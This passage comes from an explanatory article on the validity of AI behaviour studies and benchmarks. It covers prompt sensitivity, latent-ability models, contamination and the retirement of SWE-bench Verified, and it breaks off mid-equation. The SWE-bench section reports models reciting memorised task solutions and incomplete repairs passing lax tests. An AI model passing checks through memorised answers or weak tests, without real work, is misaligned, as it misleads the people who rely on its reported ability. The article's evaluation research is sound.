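# The validity of machine-behaviour studies: what tests of AI systems show about people and about deployed systems

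## What is a machine-behaviour study, and what would make its conclusions valid?

In a machine-behaviour study, researchers put an AI system under set conditions, record what it does, and use the record to describe its behaviour, much as psychologists study volunteers or zoologists study birds. Most such studies now concern large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers have given these models personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas, economic games and reasoning tests. They often draw conclusions that extend beyond the test, such as how people think or how AI products will act in everyday use. Such conclusions are ecological claims. Whether they follow from the results is a question of validity, which psychologists were debating long before language models existed.

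### Machines as subjects

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon asked whether there could be a science of artificial things alongside the science of natural ones. In *Machine behaviour* (2019), Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues took up his question and proposed a field that would study intelligent machines as "a new class of actors with particular behavioural patterns and ecology". They were thinking mainly of credit scoring, news ranking, trading programs, driverless cars and the software used in parole decisions. Language models became the main concern only later.

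They had two reasons for watching what such systems do instead of reading their code. Even the makers of a trained system often cannot trace how an input leads to an output, and companies keep code and training data secret, so outsiders see only the inputs and outputs. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also cites complexity as a reason to study the behaviour of language models.

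Rahwan and colleagues also objected that the people who studied machines were mostly the engineers who built them, and engineers measure whether a machine does its job. A score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) helps engineers improve the next version, but it poorly describes how the machine acts when its surroundings change. Rahwan and colleagues wanted to study that with the methods of the behavioural sciences, above all randomised experiments. They borrowed four questions about any behaviour from the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen: what mechanism produces it, how the individual acquires it, what function it serves, and how it evolved. They also distinguished studies that compare one machine across several conditions from studies that compare several machines in the same condition.

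They also warned that machines may behave in ways unlike any animal or person, so it is safer to borrow psychology's methods than its interpretations. According to the psychologist Zhicheng Lin in *From Prompts to Constructs* (2027), much later work has ignored this warning by giving models tests made for humans and reading the scores as if a human had taken them.

### What goes into a result

Suppose researchers have a language model play the prisoner's dilemma 100 times. In each game, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player scores nothing. A player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score more when both cooperate than when both defect. The model cooperates in 70 games, and the researchers conclude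 that AI agents, meaning models that act on someone's behalf, will bargain fairly.

The number 70 comes from testing a particular model snapshot, which is one fixed and identified version of a model. Researchers usually reach it through an API, a programming interface that lets their software send text to the model, rather than through the public chat product. Some API names include a date and refer to one snapshot, such as "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05", while a name like "gpt-5.3-chat-latest" can refer to different models in different months. The prompt is the text the researchers send, which contains the rules of the game, the names of the options and any further instructions. The task is the game itself, including the number of rounds and the opponent. A scoring rule classifies each written reply as "cooperated" or "defected". In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*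 (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues point out that a benchmark score depends on the snapshot, prompt, task and scoring rule, and also on whether the model is reached through an API or a chat product.

It depends on the settings too, and the best known of these is temperature. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability, and the software then draws one. If a token has probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, its chance at temperature $T$ is

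$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

so that low temperatures favour the likeliest token, and at temperature 0 the software always takes it. Say the model answers in one word and, at temperature 1, gives "cooperate" a probability of 0.7 and "defect" 0.3. At temperature 0.5 the chance of cooperation rises to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84 per cent. At temperature 2 it falls to 60 per cent. At temperature 0 the model cooperates in all hundred games. The snapshot, the prompt and the game are the same each time. Lin notes an awkward consequence: temperature 0 gives the most repeatable results, and may also be the setting least like ordinary use.

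### Four links from record to claim

The authors of the invented study moved from a tally to a forecast. Written out, the chain of inference has four links:

1. The recorded output. Under the scoring rule, 70 of the 100 replies count as cooperation.
2. What this model does in this test. The snapshot cooperates about 70 per cent of the time in this game, with this prompt and these settings.
3. A lasting disposition or ability. The model is cooperative.
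4. What people or deployed systems do. AI agents will bargain fairly.

Inferring the model's behaviour in the test from the record requires reliability, the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. Researchers can check this by repeating a prompt on another day, rewording it without changing its meaning, or comparing several items meant to measure the same quality. Low reliability also limits later inferences, because a measure's correlation with any outside criterion cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. A questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40 can therefore correlate at most about 0.63 with anything else. High reliability does not guarantee validity. In Lin's illustration, a clinical thermometer in boiling water gives the same maximum reading every time, but that reading is not the water's temperature.

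To explain why the model behaved as it did, a study also needs internal validity at this link, meaning that the factor varied, and nothing else, caused the effect. Lin describes a cultural study in which simulated Chinese subjects received prompts in Chinese and simulated Americans received them in English. Any difference between the groups could come from culture or language, and the design gives no way to tell which.

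Construct validity matters when a study infers a disposition from behaviour on a test. A construct is an unobserved quality, such as cooperativeness, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its designers say it measures. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sorts the evidence for construct validity into several kinds. The tasks should cover the whole construct, not just the part that is easy to score. Scores should correlate with related measures but not with unrelated ones, and should agree with some criterion outside the test. Some theorists hold a stricter causal account, cited by Lin, on which a measure is valid only if the quality exists in the subject and changes in it change the score.

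The last link requires external validity, the degree to which a result holds for other subjects, tasks, settings and times. One part of it is ecological validity, the degree to which behaviour in the test predicts behaviour in ordinary use.

Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, trace the term "ecological validity" to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who used it differently, for the correlation between a cue at the senses, such as an image on the retina, and an object in the world. Brunswik's remedy for results that fail to generalise was representative design, in which the experimenter first states the conditions that the result should cover and then samples stimuli, tasks and situations from them, just as one samples people from a population. Later writers conflated the two ideas. Holleman and colleagues find the modern term so vague that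 they would rather have researchers name the particular context they care about. The advice suits AI well, since "deployed agents" is too vague and a study could instead name a context such as "purchasing software that haggles with suppliers by email".

The psychologist Mark Schmuckler made the term "ecological validity" more usable in 2001 by splitting it into three dimensions. Wang and colleagues adapt them to language models as content (what goes into the model), task (what the model has to do) and context (where the exchange takes place). A test can be realistic on one dimension and artificial on the others.

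A test that looks realistic does not necessarily predict behaviour outside the test. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), which draws on aggression experiments, argues that the meaning subjects give to a situation matters more than its surface realism, and that whether a laboratory result carries over is an empirical question. That question has been partly answered for human subjects. Replication Index's *Social-Psychology Textbook Audit* (2019) quotes a 2012 review by Mitchell of 217 comparisons between laboratory and field results. Laboratory results in industrial and organisational psychology predicted field results best, while effects from social psychology laboratories were the most likely to change sign in the field. Given that much variation within one discipline, there is little reason to trust all tests on machines or to distrust them all.

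### Where the invented study could fail

A study can record a system's behaviour incorrectly. For example, a scoring rule that searches for the word "cooperate" will count the reply "I would cooperate, provided that the other player does" as cooperation, even though the reply is conditional.

The next step is to estimate the model's underlying rate of cooperation. If the hundred games are independent draws under fixed conditions, 70 cooperative choices give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 60 to 78 per cent. But suppose the study used ten wordings of the rules for ten games each, and the model always cooperated under seven wordings and never under the other three. The total is still 70, but the study now has only ten observations of how the model plays across different wordings, and the interval widens to about 40 to 89 per cent. Lin warns against the same mistake on a larger scale,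 counting a thousand outputs from one model as a thousand participants. And if the study used an API name that does not pin down a snapshot, version drift (a change in behaviour over time, here under an unchanged name) may have mixed two models into one figure.

One game can't rule out all the other explanations for the model's choices, so it isn't enough to show that the model is "cooperative". The model may choose whichever option comes first. It may reproduce discussions of the game from its training data, which is called contamination. Or it may respond to demand characteristics, cues in the prompt that reveal what the experimenter expects. Each of these would produce 70 cooperative choices but lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

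The word "fairly" is also a problem. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) sets out a scheme by Wallach and colleagues that separates a background concept, a systematised concept, the measuring instrument and the resulting measurements. Here the background concept is fairness in its loose, everyday sense. The study never systematised it, for instance as "proposes divisions that both sides would accept if they had the same information". Its instrument, the prisoner's dilemma, doesn't involve dividing anything. Players don't make offers, hide a reserve price or walk away, so a model could cooperate in every game and still bargain ruthlessly.

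Even a sound measure of fairness would not be enough to support the final claim, because the test differs from a real negotiation in content, task and context. A real negotiation involves contracts, market prices and messages from a person who wants something, while the test used a table of points. It also runs over many turns and ends in agreed terms, while the test ended in one word. A deployed agent works under a company's hidden instructions, with tools and a memory, for a client whose interests oppose those of the other side. An instruction to get the lowest price might outweigh any inclination measured in the game. The claim is also about "AI agents" in general, although only one snapshot was tested.

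### Larger claims need more evidence

The invented study could still support a narrow claim, such as "This snapshot cooperated in 70 of 100 games under these conditions." Under Lin's dual-validity framework for psychology, stronger claims need more evidence. The framework combines psychometrics, the theory of psychological measurement, which is used to establish what a score means, with the theory of causal inference, which is used to judge whether a design supports a conclusion about cause and how far that conclusion reaches. Research on models needs both because the same output is often both a measurement and an experimental outcome. For example, researchers may use the answer "cooperate" to measure a model's cooperativeness and to test the effect of changing the prompt. If the measure is bad, the experiment tracks noise, and an apparent trait may be an artefact of the prompt if the experiment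 is confounded.

In a companion paper, Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, matches four uses of a model to the evidence that each requires. In outline:

| Use of the model | Claim | Main evidence added |
|---|---|---|
| Research tool, for example to sort survey answers | The model does this task accurately | Agreement with human coders or another accepted standard |
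| Object of study | The model shows this pattern of behaviour | Reliability and construct validity; internal validity if the study tests a cause |
| Simulator of people | Its outputs match those of a stated human population | A match with data from that population |
| Model of human thinking | Its processes resemble human ones | Interventions inside the model showing that the supposed mechanism produces the behaviour |

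The requirements in the second row include evidence about the process that generates the answers, which seems a lot to ask of a purely behavioural statement. If "cooperative" means only that a model tends to choose the cooperative option across many kinds of situation, then testing many kinds of situation ought to be enough, whatever goes on inside the model. Lin allows for this reading by recommending "computational analogs", versions of psychological constructs that keep their role in a theory without assuming human mechanisms.

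The framework also has no row for deployed products. When the model itself is the object of study, the workflow lists external validity as recommended, not required. This is reasonable as long as the conclusions are only about the model tested, but a forecast about AI agents at work requires evidence from outside the test.

### Mook's defence of artificial experiments

Some experiments do not need to resemble ordinary life, as the psychologist Douglas Mook argued in his 1983 article *In Defense of External Invalidity*. Critics kept faulting laboratory studies for odd samples and artificial settings. Mook replied that researchers often did not intend to generalise to the outside world. They were testing a theory's prediction about what would happen in the laboratory. An artificial finding can also matter because it shows "what can occur, even if it rarely does".

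W. W. Norton's *The Criteria of Sound Research* describes an experiment in which Robert Zajonc showed Americans made-up Turkish words and fake Chinese characters, some many times and others only a few. The more often people saw one, the more they thought it meant something good. People don't meet this situation in daily life, but its strangeness was useful because they had no earlier associations with the words or characters that could explain the result.

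Machine-behaviour studies can qualify for the same exemption. Suppose a theory holds that training a model on human approval makes it more cooperative. Researchers could have snapshots of the model from before and after that training each play the same bare prisoner's dilemma. A clear lack of difference would count against the theory, however little the game resembles commerce. The study would still need reliability, internal validity and construct validity, because Mook's argument doesn't remove those requirements. Nor does his argument support the sentence about AI agents bargaining fairly, since that sentence is a forecast about ordinary use.

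Authors are tempted to treat evidence that an effect can occur as evidence that it commonly does. *On effects that do occur* (2023), which builds on Mook's distinction, gives an example from research on people. Song and Schwarz found in 2009 that people judged food additives with hard-to-pronounce names to be more harmful. Bahník and Vranka repeated the experiment in 2017 with the same ten names and got the same result. When they used fifty new names, generated by a standard procedure, the effect disappeared. The original study had shown that the effect can occur, but not how often people encounter the conditions that produce it.

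According to *Promises and Perils of Experimentation* (2021), whether an experiment needs external validity depends on its purpose. Researchers testing a theory can do without it, but those who want to document a phenomenon, develop a theory or advise policymakers cannot. The paper also describes a problem that experimental economists have long known. Results from one kind of experiment shape a theory, and the theory shapes the next experiments. The two come to fit each other and become less connected to behaviour outside the experiments. A theory of machine cooperation built from prisoner's dilemmas and tested only on more prisoner's dilemmas would be open to this problem.

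## Does a benchmark measure what its name says?

Researchers usually name a benchmark after an ability or a virtue, such as reasoning, language understanding or safety. Readers then take a high score as evidence of that quality, which is justified only if the benchmark actually measures it (construct validity). GSM8K, for example, consists of school arithmetic word problems, and a model passes each one by giving the right final number. Its creators presented it as a way to probe informal reasoning. But a wrong answer may come from a misread question or an arithmetic error, and a right answer may be memorised.

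### How benchmark makers justify their claims

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how benchmark makers support their claims about what the benchmarks measure. They started with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened out off-topic papers, and 29 experts reviewed the remaining 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. An expert then answered a fixed list of questions about each paper.

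| What the paper does | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines the construct | 78.2% |
| Chooses at least some items to cover a stated range of tasks | 55.2% |
| Draws at least some items at random from such a range | 17.1% |
| Takes all its items from whatever data were at hand | 12.3% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test when comparing results | 16.0% |
| Gives evidence for construct validity | 53.4% |
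| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

The experts judged nearly half of the definitions counted in the top row to be contested ("harmlessness" is a typical case), so only about 41 per cent of the benchmarks had a definition that most of the field would accept. The rows on sampling matter because a benchmark's items stand for a much larger set of possible items. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so it uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it therefore does not predict how well the model will handle large numbers.

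These percentages are approximate. When two experts coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish outside the conferences, and it recorded what authors wrote about validity, not whether their benchmarks work.

### Same label, different rankings

One way to check whether benchmarks measure what their names say is to run many models on them and compare how the models rank. Two reasoning benchmarks should produce more similar rankings than a reasoning benchmark and a bias benchmark. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They set aside eight benchmarks, either because the scores barely separated the models or because the results depended on how models formatted their answers.

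Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between the benchmarks' rankings of models were frequently near zero or negative. In capability testing, reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other, so the two labels may not refer to separate abilities. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

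Scores on BBQ, a popular bias test, may also reflect reasoning ability. One item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model with a stereotype about men will answer "John", but a model that reasons badly may give the same answer. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings by BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model, so a more capable model could look fairer without being fairer.

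Weak agreement between tests does not always mean that they measure badly. If a model refuses to help with weapons but writes insults on request, a refusal test about weapons and one about insults will disagree even if both are sound. Desai and colleagues accept this. They also concede that they did not control for a single general ability that may raise scores on every test.

### Estimating ability from many scores

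Psychologists handle that kind of problem with latent-variable models, which treat test scores as noisy signs of a few unobserved qualities. The simplest is

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here $x$ lists one model's scores on several tasks, and $f$ lists its levels on a smaller number of abilities. The matrix $L$ holds the weight of each ability in each task, and $e$ is error specific to each task, such as the effect of a confusing answer format. Researchers observe only $x$ and estimate the rest from how scores rise and fall together across many models. They assume that scores correlate because the tasks draw on common abilities. Two mathematics tasks should then depend heavily on an ability that matters much less for a history task.

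Language models complicate this because their size, measured by the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), affects almost everything they do. For example, Ilić and Gignac reported a general ability factor across many models, but such a factor might mostly reflect model size. Observational scaling laws, a rival method from computer science, extracts the directions along which scores vary most and uses them as abilities. It has no term $e$, so it counts the quirks of each benchmark as ability.

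Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, kept the error term and put size into the equation for ability:

$$f = w\log n + \varepsilon$$

The number of parameters is $n$, and $w$ is the rate at which each ability grows with size. The remainder $\varepsilon$ allows two models of equal size to differ in ability. Scores then follow an S-shaped curve that starts at the level of guessing (25 per cent for a question with four options) and flattens near 100 per cent.

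Kearns fitted this "structured capabilities model" to the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles. In an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variation and rose with model size. In the structured model, three factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Kearns concludes that the single factor had been a stand-in for size. The thesis's other results make that doubtful. A version with the S-shaped curve but no term for size gave almost the same split (41, 37 and 14 per cent), so the curve seems to have done more than the correction for size to break up the large factor.

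Kearns also tested prediction by withholding one task at a time, estimating abilities from the other 18, and forecasting how the top fifth of models would score on the missing task. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model beat size alone on all 19 tasks. Its lead over observational scaling laws was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and a single task accounts for about 70 per cent of it. The thesis therefore gives good evidence that abilities estimated from several tasks predict a new task better than size does. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) offers similar evidence for agents. On every benchmark it compared, estimates of latent ability agreed better than average scores did with the models' results reported elsewhere.

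All 19 of Kearns's tasks were multiple-choice puzzles from one collection. Skill at such puzzles may not be what people mean by reasoning.

### Contamination and how to detect it

Pooling many scores reduces the errors peculiar to one benchmark, but it helps less if models have already seen the answers to most of them. Suppose a model remembers the answers to a share $m$ of the items and can solve a share $a$ of the rest. Its score will be

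$$s = m + (1-m)a$$

A model that can solve 60 per cent of such problems and remembers a quarter of the answers will score 70 per cent.

New items of the same kind and difficulty remove $m$ and leave $a$. Bean and colleagues cite a test of this sort, in which scores were significantly lower on new questions similar to those in GSM8K. Paraphrasing the old items takes less work, and it should lower the score of a model that memorised the exact text more than that of one that works the problem out. But rewording can lower scores even without contamination. Researchers can also sort items by date and compare scores on those written before and after the end of the model's training data. A sudden fall at that point suggests memorisation, provided the later items are no harder.

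Benchmark makers can put a "canary" in their files, a unique string of characters that lets developers filter the files out of training data. A model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on them. Canaries don't prevent or reveal a slower kind of contamination that Bean and colleagues describe, in which developers keep whatever techniques raise the score on a popular benchmark. Their models come to fit the test even if no item enters the training data.

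### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a bug report or feature request in one of 12 public software projects. The model receives the report or request, along with the code as it stood before developers addressed it, and writes a change. The model passes if its change satisfies tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older version and discarded the unfair ones.

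OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026 and explained its decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of these tasks. For instance, the hidden tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the task description, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails.

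That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent, and the leading models scored close to that. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added it.

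OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question three models from different companies over 15 turns per task to draw out anything they remembered. All three could recite details of some tasks or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, reproduced specifics of the description and the exact repair. This is good evidence that contamination happened, but it does not show how much contamination raised scores, and OpenAI published no corrected score. Because flawed tests lowered scores and remembered solutions raised them, the total does not show how well a model programs. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

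OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. The best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80 per cent, it must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be undeserved, because some broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass them.

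### Right once and right every time

Even when a benchmark's questions are sound and uncontaminated, its main score is usually an average over one attempt per question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information is lost in that average. Its 544 questions are meant to be easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times.

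The five best models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get a whole family right, with four tries at each of the four variants and no mistake in any of the 16. On that measure the same five averaged 86 per cent. The arithmetic is unforgiving. A model that answers a question correctly in five of its six tries has a single-try accuracy of 83 per cent, but if one picks four of those six tries at random, the chance that all four are correct is only

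$$\binom{5}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4} = \frac{5}{15} = \frac13$$

The distribution of errors matters as much as their number. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8 per cent of single tries. If its errors had been random, it would have answered about 70 per cent of questions correctly on all 16 tries. It did so on 92.4 per cent, because it mostly failed the same few questions every time. A company can find such consistent errors before it deploys a model and work around them. Intermittent errors are harder to find, because a model can pass a check and later fail the same question. Across the 18 models, consistent and intermittent errors each caused roughly half of the shortfall.

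Average accuracy suits someone who will check the answers or can tolerate a known proportion of mistakes. Consistency matters more to someone who wants to leave the model unattended. Neither figure measures the worst case, which would require searching for the questions the model gets wrong most often.

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a trial panel had failed it, so the error rates do not carry over to everyday questions. People found the exam less easy than its name suggests. Their single answers to the original question in each family were right 91 per cent of the time, and they were not asked to be right 16 times in a row. The name is also broader than the content, as some 73 per cent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its consistency rose from 55 to 98 per cent on mathematical and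 algorithmic tasks, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on vision tasks. The exam's single total therefore seems to combine at least two different abilities.

### Can benchmarks be repaired?

An older criticism holds that some benchmarks cannot be fixed because of what they claim to measure. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, took their title from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum of everything in the world. Its rooms are arbitrary, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They compared ImageNet, a huge set of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a collection of language tasks, to this museum. Researchers treated high scores on these benchmarks as progress towards general vision or general language understanding, but any dataset is finite and reflects the circumstances in which it was made, and the makers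 had chosen tasks largely for convenience.

Raji and colleagues did not object to benchmarks for narrow, practical jobs. In the 1980s the American defence research agency DARPA backed shared tests of speech recognition and translation, and researchers could judge whether the test data resembled the job. They cannot make that comparison for "language understanding", because it is not a particular job.

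Nobody has a list of all the tasks that general ability covers, so a benchmark cannot sample from one. This is a harder problem than the benchmark's finite size. An opinion poll is finite too, but it can represent a country because the pollster has a list of the population to sample from. Latent-variable models do not solve the problem, since they can find only abilities that the chosen tasks share.

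The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, is more hopeful. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". For example, ImageNet did not faithfully represent the visual world, but a neural network's win on it in 2012 set off the boom in deep learning.

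A flawed test could have this effect if it ranked methods correctly but gave them the wrong scores, since a researcher choosing between two methods needs only the ranking. Some recent results fit that idea. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests, three AI judges ranked 1,602 pieces of work in nearly the same order but disagreed about how good the work was. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a set of unpublished tasks ranked models almost as the public tasks had (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 means identical order). The scores were also close, differing by 2.7 points on average.

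But these comparisons are within one benchmark, with new judges or new items of the same kind, so stable rankings are evidence of reliability, not of construct validity. Desai and colleagues found that different benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked models differently. Contamination can also change the rankings if one developer's training data contain more of the answers than another's.

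The models' ranking is also not enough for every purpose. Two of the three K-Bench judges gave two of the nine models 8 points or more, and the third gave none of them that many. A laboratory deciding whether any of the nine is good enough to use would need to know which judge was right.

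## How much does the result depend on the wording of the prompt?

Even for a sound benchmark question, someone has to choose how the prompt introduces the question, labels the options and asks for the answer. Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's answers caused by these choices alone, while the question keeps its meaning. Telling a different story around a game changes the meaning, so it is a separate problem. The invented study of the prisoner's dilemma included a model that always cooperated under seven wordings and never under the other three, and some real results have been nearly as extreme.

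### Layout and paraphrase

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested the changes that ought to matter least: capital letters, spacing, the style of numbering, and the mark between a label such as "Passage" and the text after it. They wrote rules to generate layouts a person might plausibly choose, drew ten at random for each of 53 tasks, and recorded the spread, meaning the best accuracy minus the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest they found was 76, with Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. The spread remained considerable with larger models, with more worked examples in the prompt, and with training to follow instructions.

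Changing the layout could also reverse a comparison between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one layout, switching to a second layout gave the other model a lead of at least two points 14 per cent of the time. In 76 per cent of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. The significance test allowed for chance in the choice of questions, but not in the choice of layout.

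Those models are now several generations old, and people vary their words more than their punctuation. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Mizrahi and colleagues that tested paraphrased prompts on 20 models and 39 tasks, with more than 6.5 million instances. Paraphrasing changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks and on five paraphrases of each question. GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases, and the answer options stayed the same. Across the six versions, the average model changed its answer on 15 to 30 per cent of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Scores mostly fell on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models did worse and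 only one did better. Average accuracy over all models and benchmarks was about 59 per cent on the original wording and 54 per cent on the first or last paraphrase, though the two averages may not cover exactly the same questions.

Changing the wording of the prompt had little effect on how the models ranked. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so roughly 95 per cent or more of the pairs of models kept their order. High agreement is to be expected here, because average accuracy ranged from 24 to 87 per cent and most pairs were far apart to begin with. A new wording can still change the order of models with similar accuracy.

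The scores may have fallen because of contamination, the rewording itself, or both. Lunardi and colleagues suspect contamination in the older benchmarks, where more models did worse on the paraphrases, but that trend is based on six benchmarks and was not statistically significant.

They also found that the more consistent of the smaller models tended to be less accurate, which they could not fully explain. Their table of scores suggests that some models gave the same option number every time, which would make them completely insensitive to wording but also useless. Four models had the same scores as one another on all six benchmarks, between 22 and 27 per cent, as one would expect if all four always chose the same option number.

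### Three reasons for one "no"

Unlike benchmark questions, moral questions don't have right answers, so a single reply can't show that the wording affected it. A common check is to ask a model whether it approves of an action and, in a separate conversation, whether it opposes the same action. The answers are often both "yes" or both "no".

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, looked for the cause. Huang gave 20 moral dilemmas, on matters such as assisted dying and sacrificing someone to save others, to ten frontier models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Counting different reasoning settings separately, the study tested 23 configurations over 1.35 million trials. The main analysis uses 18 of the dilemmas because some models refused to answer the other two.

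Each dilemma offers a choice between breaking a moral rule for the greater good and keeping it. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether it approves of breaking the rule, tells it to answer "yes or no", and gets "no". The answer may reflect a verdict against breaking the rule, which is what the researcher wants to measure. It may instead reflect a bias towards the word "no", whatever the question, or towards whichever option the prompt lists last. If the researcher asks whether the model opposes breaking the rule, "no" expresses the opposite verdict, but it is still the same word and still listed last. Reversing the question can therefore reveal a bias, but it can't show whether the bias is towards the word or its position.

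Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model endorses the course when endorsing it takes a "yes", and $p_-$ the probability when endorsing it takes a "no". Then

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

where $z$ is the model's stance and $b$ is its bias, each on a scale from −1 to 1. A model that answers consistently has $p_+ = p_-$ and no bias. Now take a model that says "yes" to "do you approve?" 90 per cent of the time and "no" to "do you oppose?" 30 per cent of the time. Its stance is 0.9 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.2, a mild lean towards the course, and its bias is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, a strong pull towards "yes". A researcher who asked only the first question would report 90 per cent support, and one who asked only the second would report 30.

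To separate word from position, Huang also reversed the printed order, so that half the prompts asked for "no or yes". This is a crossed design: every version of one factor appears with every version of the other. Call the bias $d_{\text{yes first}}$ under one order and $d_{\text{no first}}$ under the other. A pull towards a word has the same sign under both orders, while a pull towards a position changes sign, so

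$$b_{\text{word}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{\text{yes first}} + d_{\text{no first}}), \qquad b_{\text{position}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{\text{yes first}} - d_{\text{no first}})$$

and the two add up to the bias that the ordinary check finds with "yes" printed first.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off, that bias was −0.91, so the model answered "no" to almost everything. Of this, −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from its position. Both effects favoured "no" when it came last, but they opposed each other when "yes" came last, and the bias shrank to about −0.5.

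Answering "yes" means both choosing a word and affirming what the question proposes, so a pull towards the word could still cancel a pull away from affirming, or the reverse. Huang therefore had the models answer "A" or "B" instead of "yes" or "no", and independently varied the question, which letter meant yes, and the order in which the letters were printed, giving eight versions. Huang calls any lean towards the affirmative answer that remains after balancing out the letters and their positions "verdict attachment".

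| Configuration, without reasoning | Bias in the ordinary check | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

GPT-5.6-Luna passes the ordinary check, since −0.08 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it has the largest verdict attachment of all the configurations. The result also appeared when Huang replaced the letters with numerals and other labels. But when Huang reworded the whole question in a supplementary experiment, instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", Luna's verdict attachment dropped to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. Sonnet 4.5's pull towards "no" grew slightly with the same rewording. Sonnet 4.5's bias therefore looks robust, while Luna's may depend on one way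 of wording the question.

A small bias can also mean that the dilemmas were too easy for the model. Huang describes this with the equation

$$p_\pm = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

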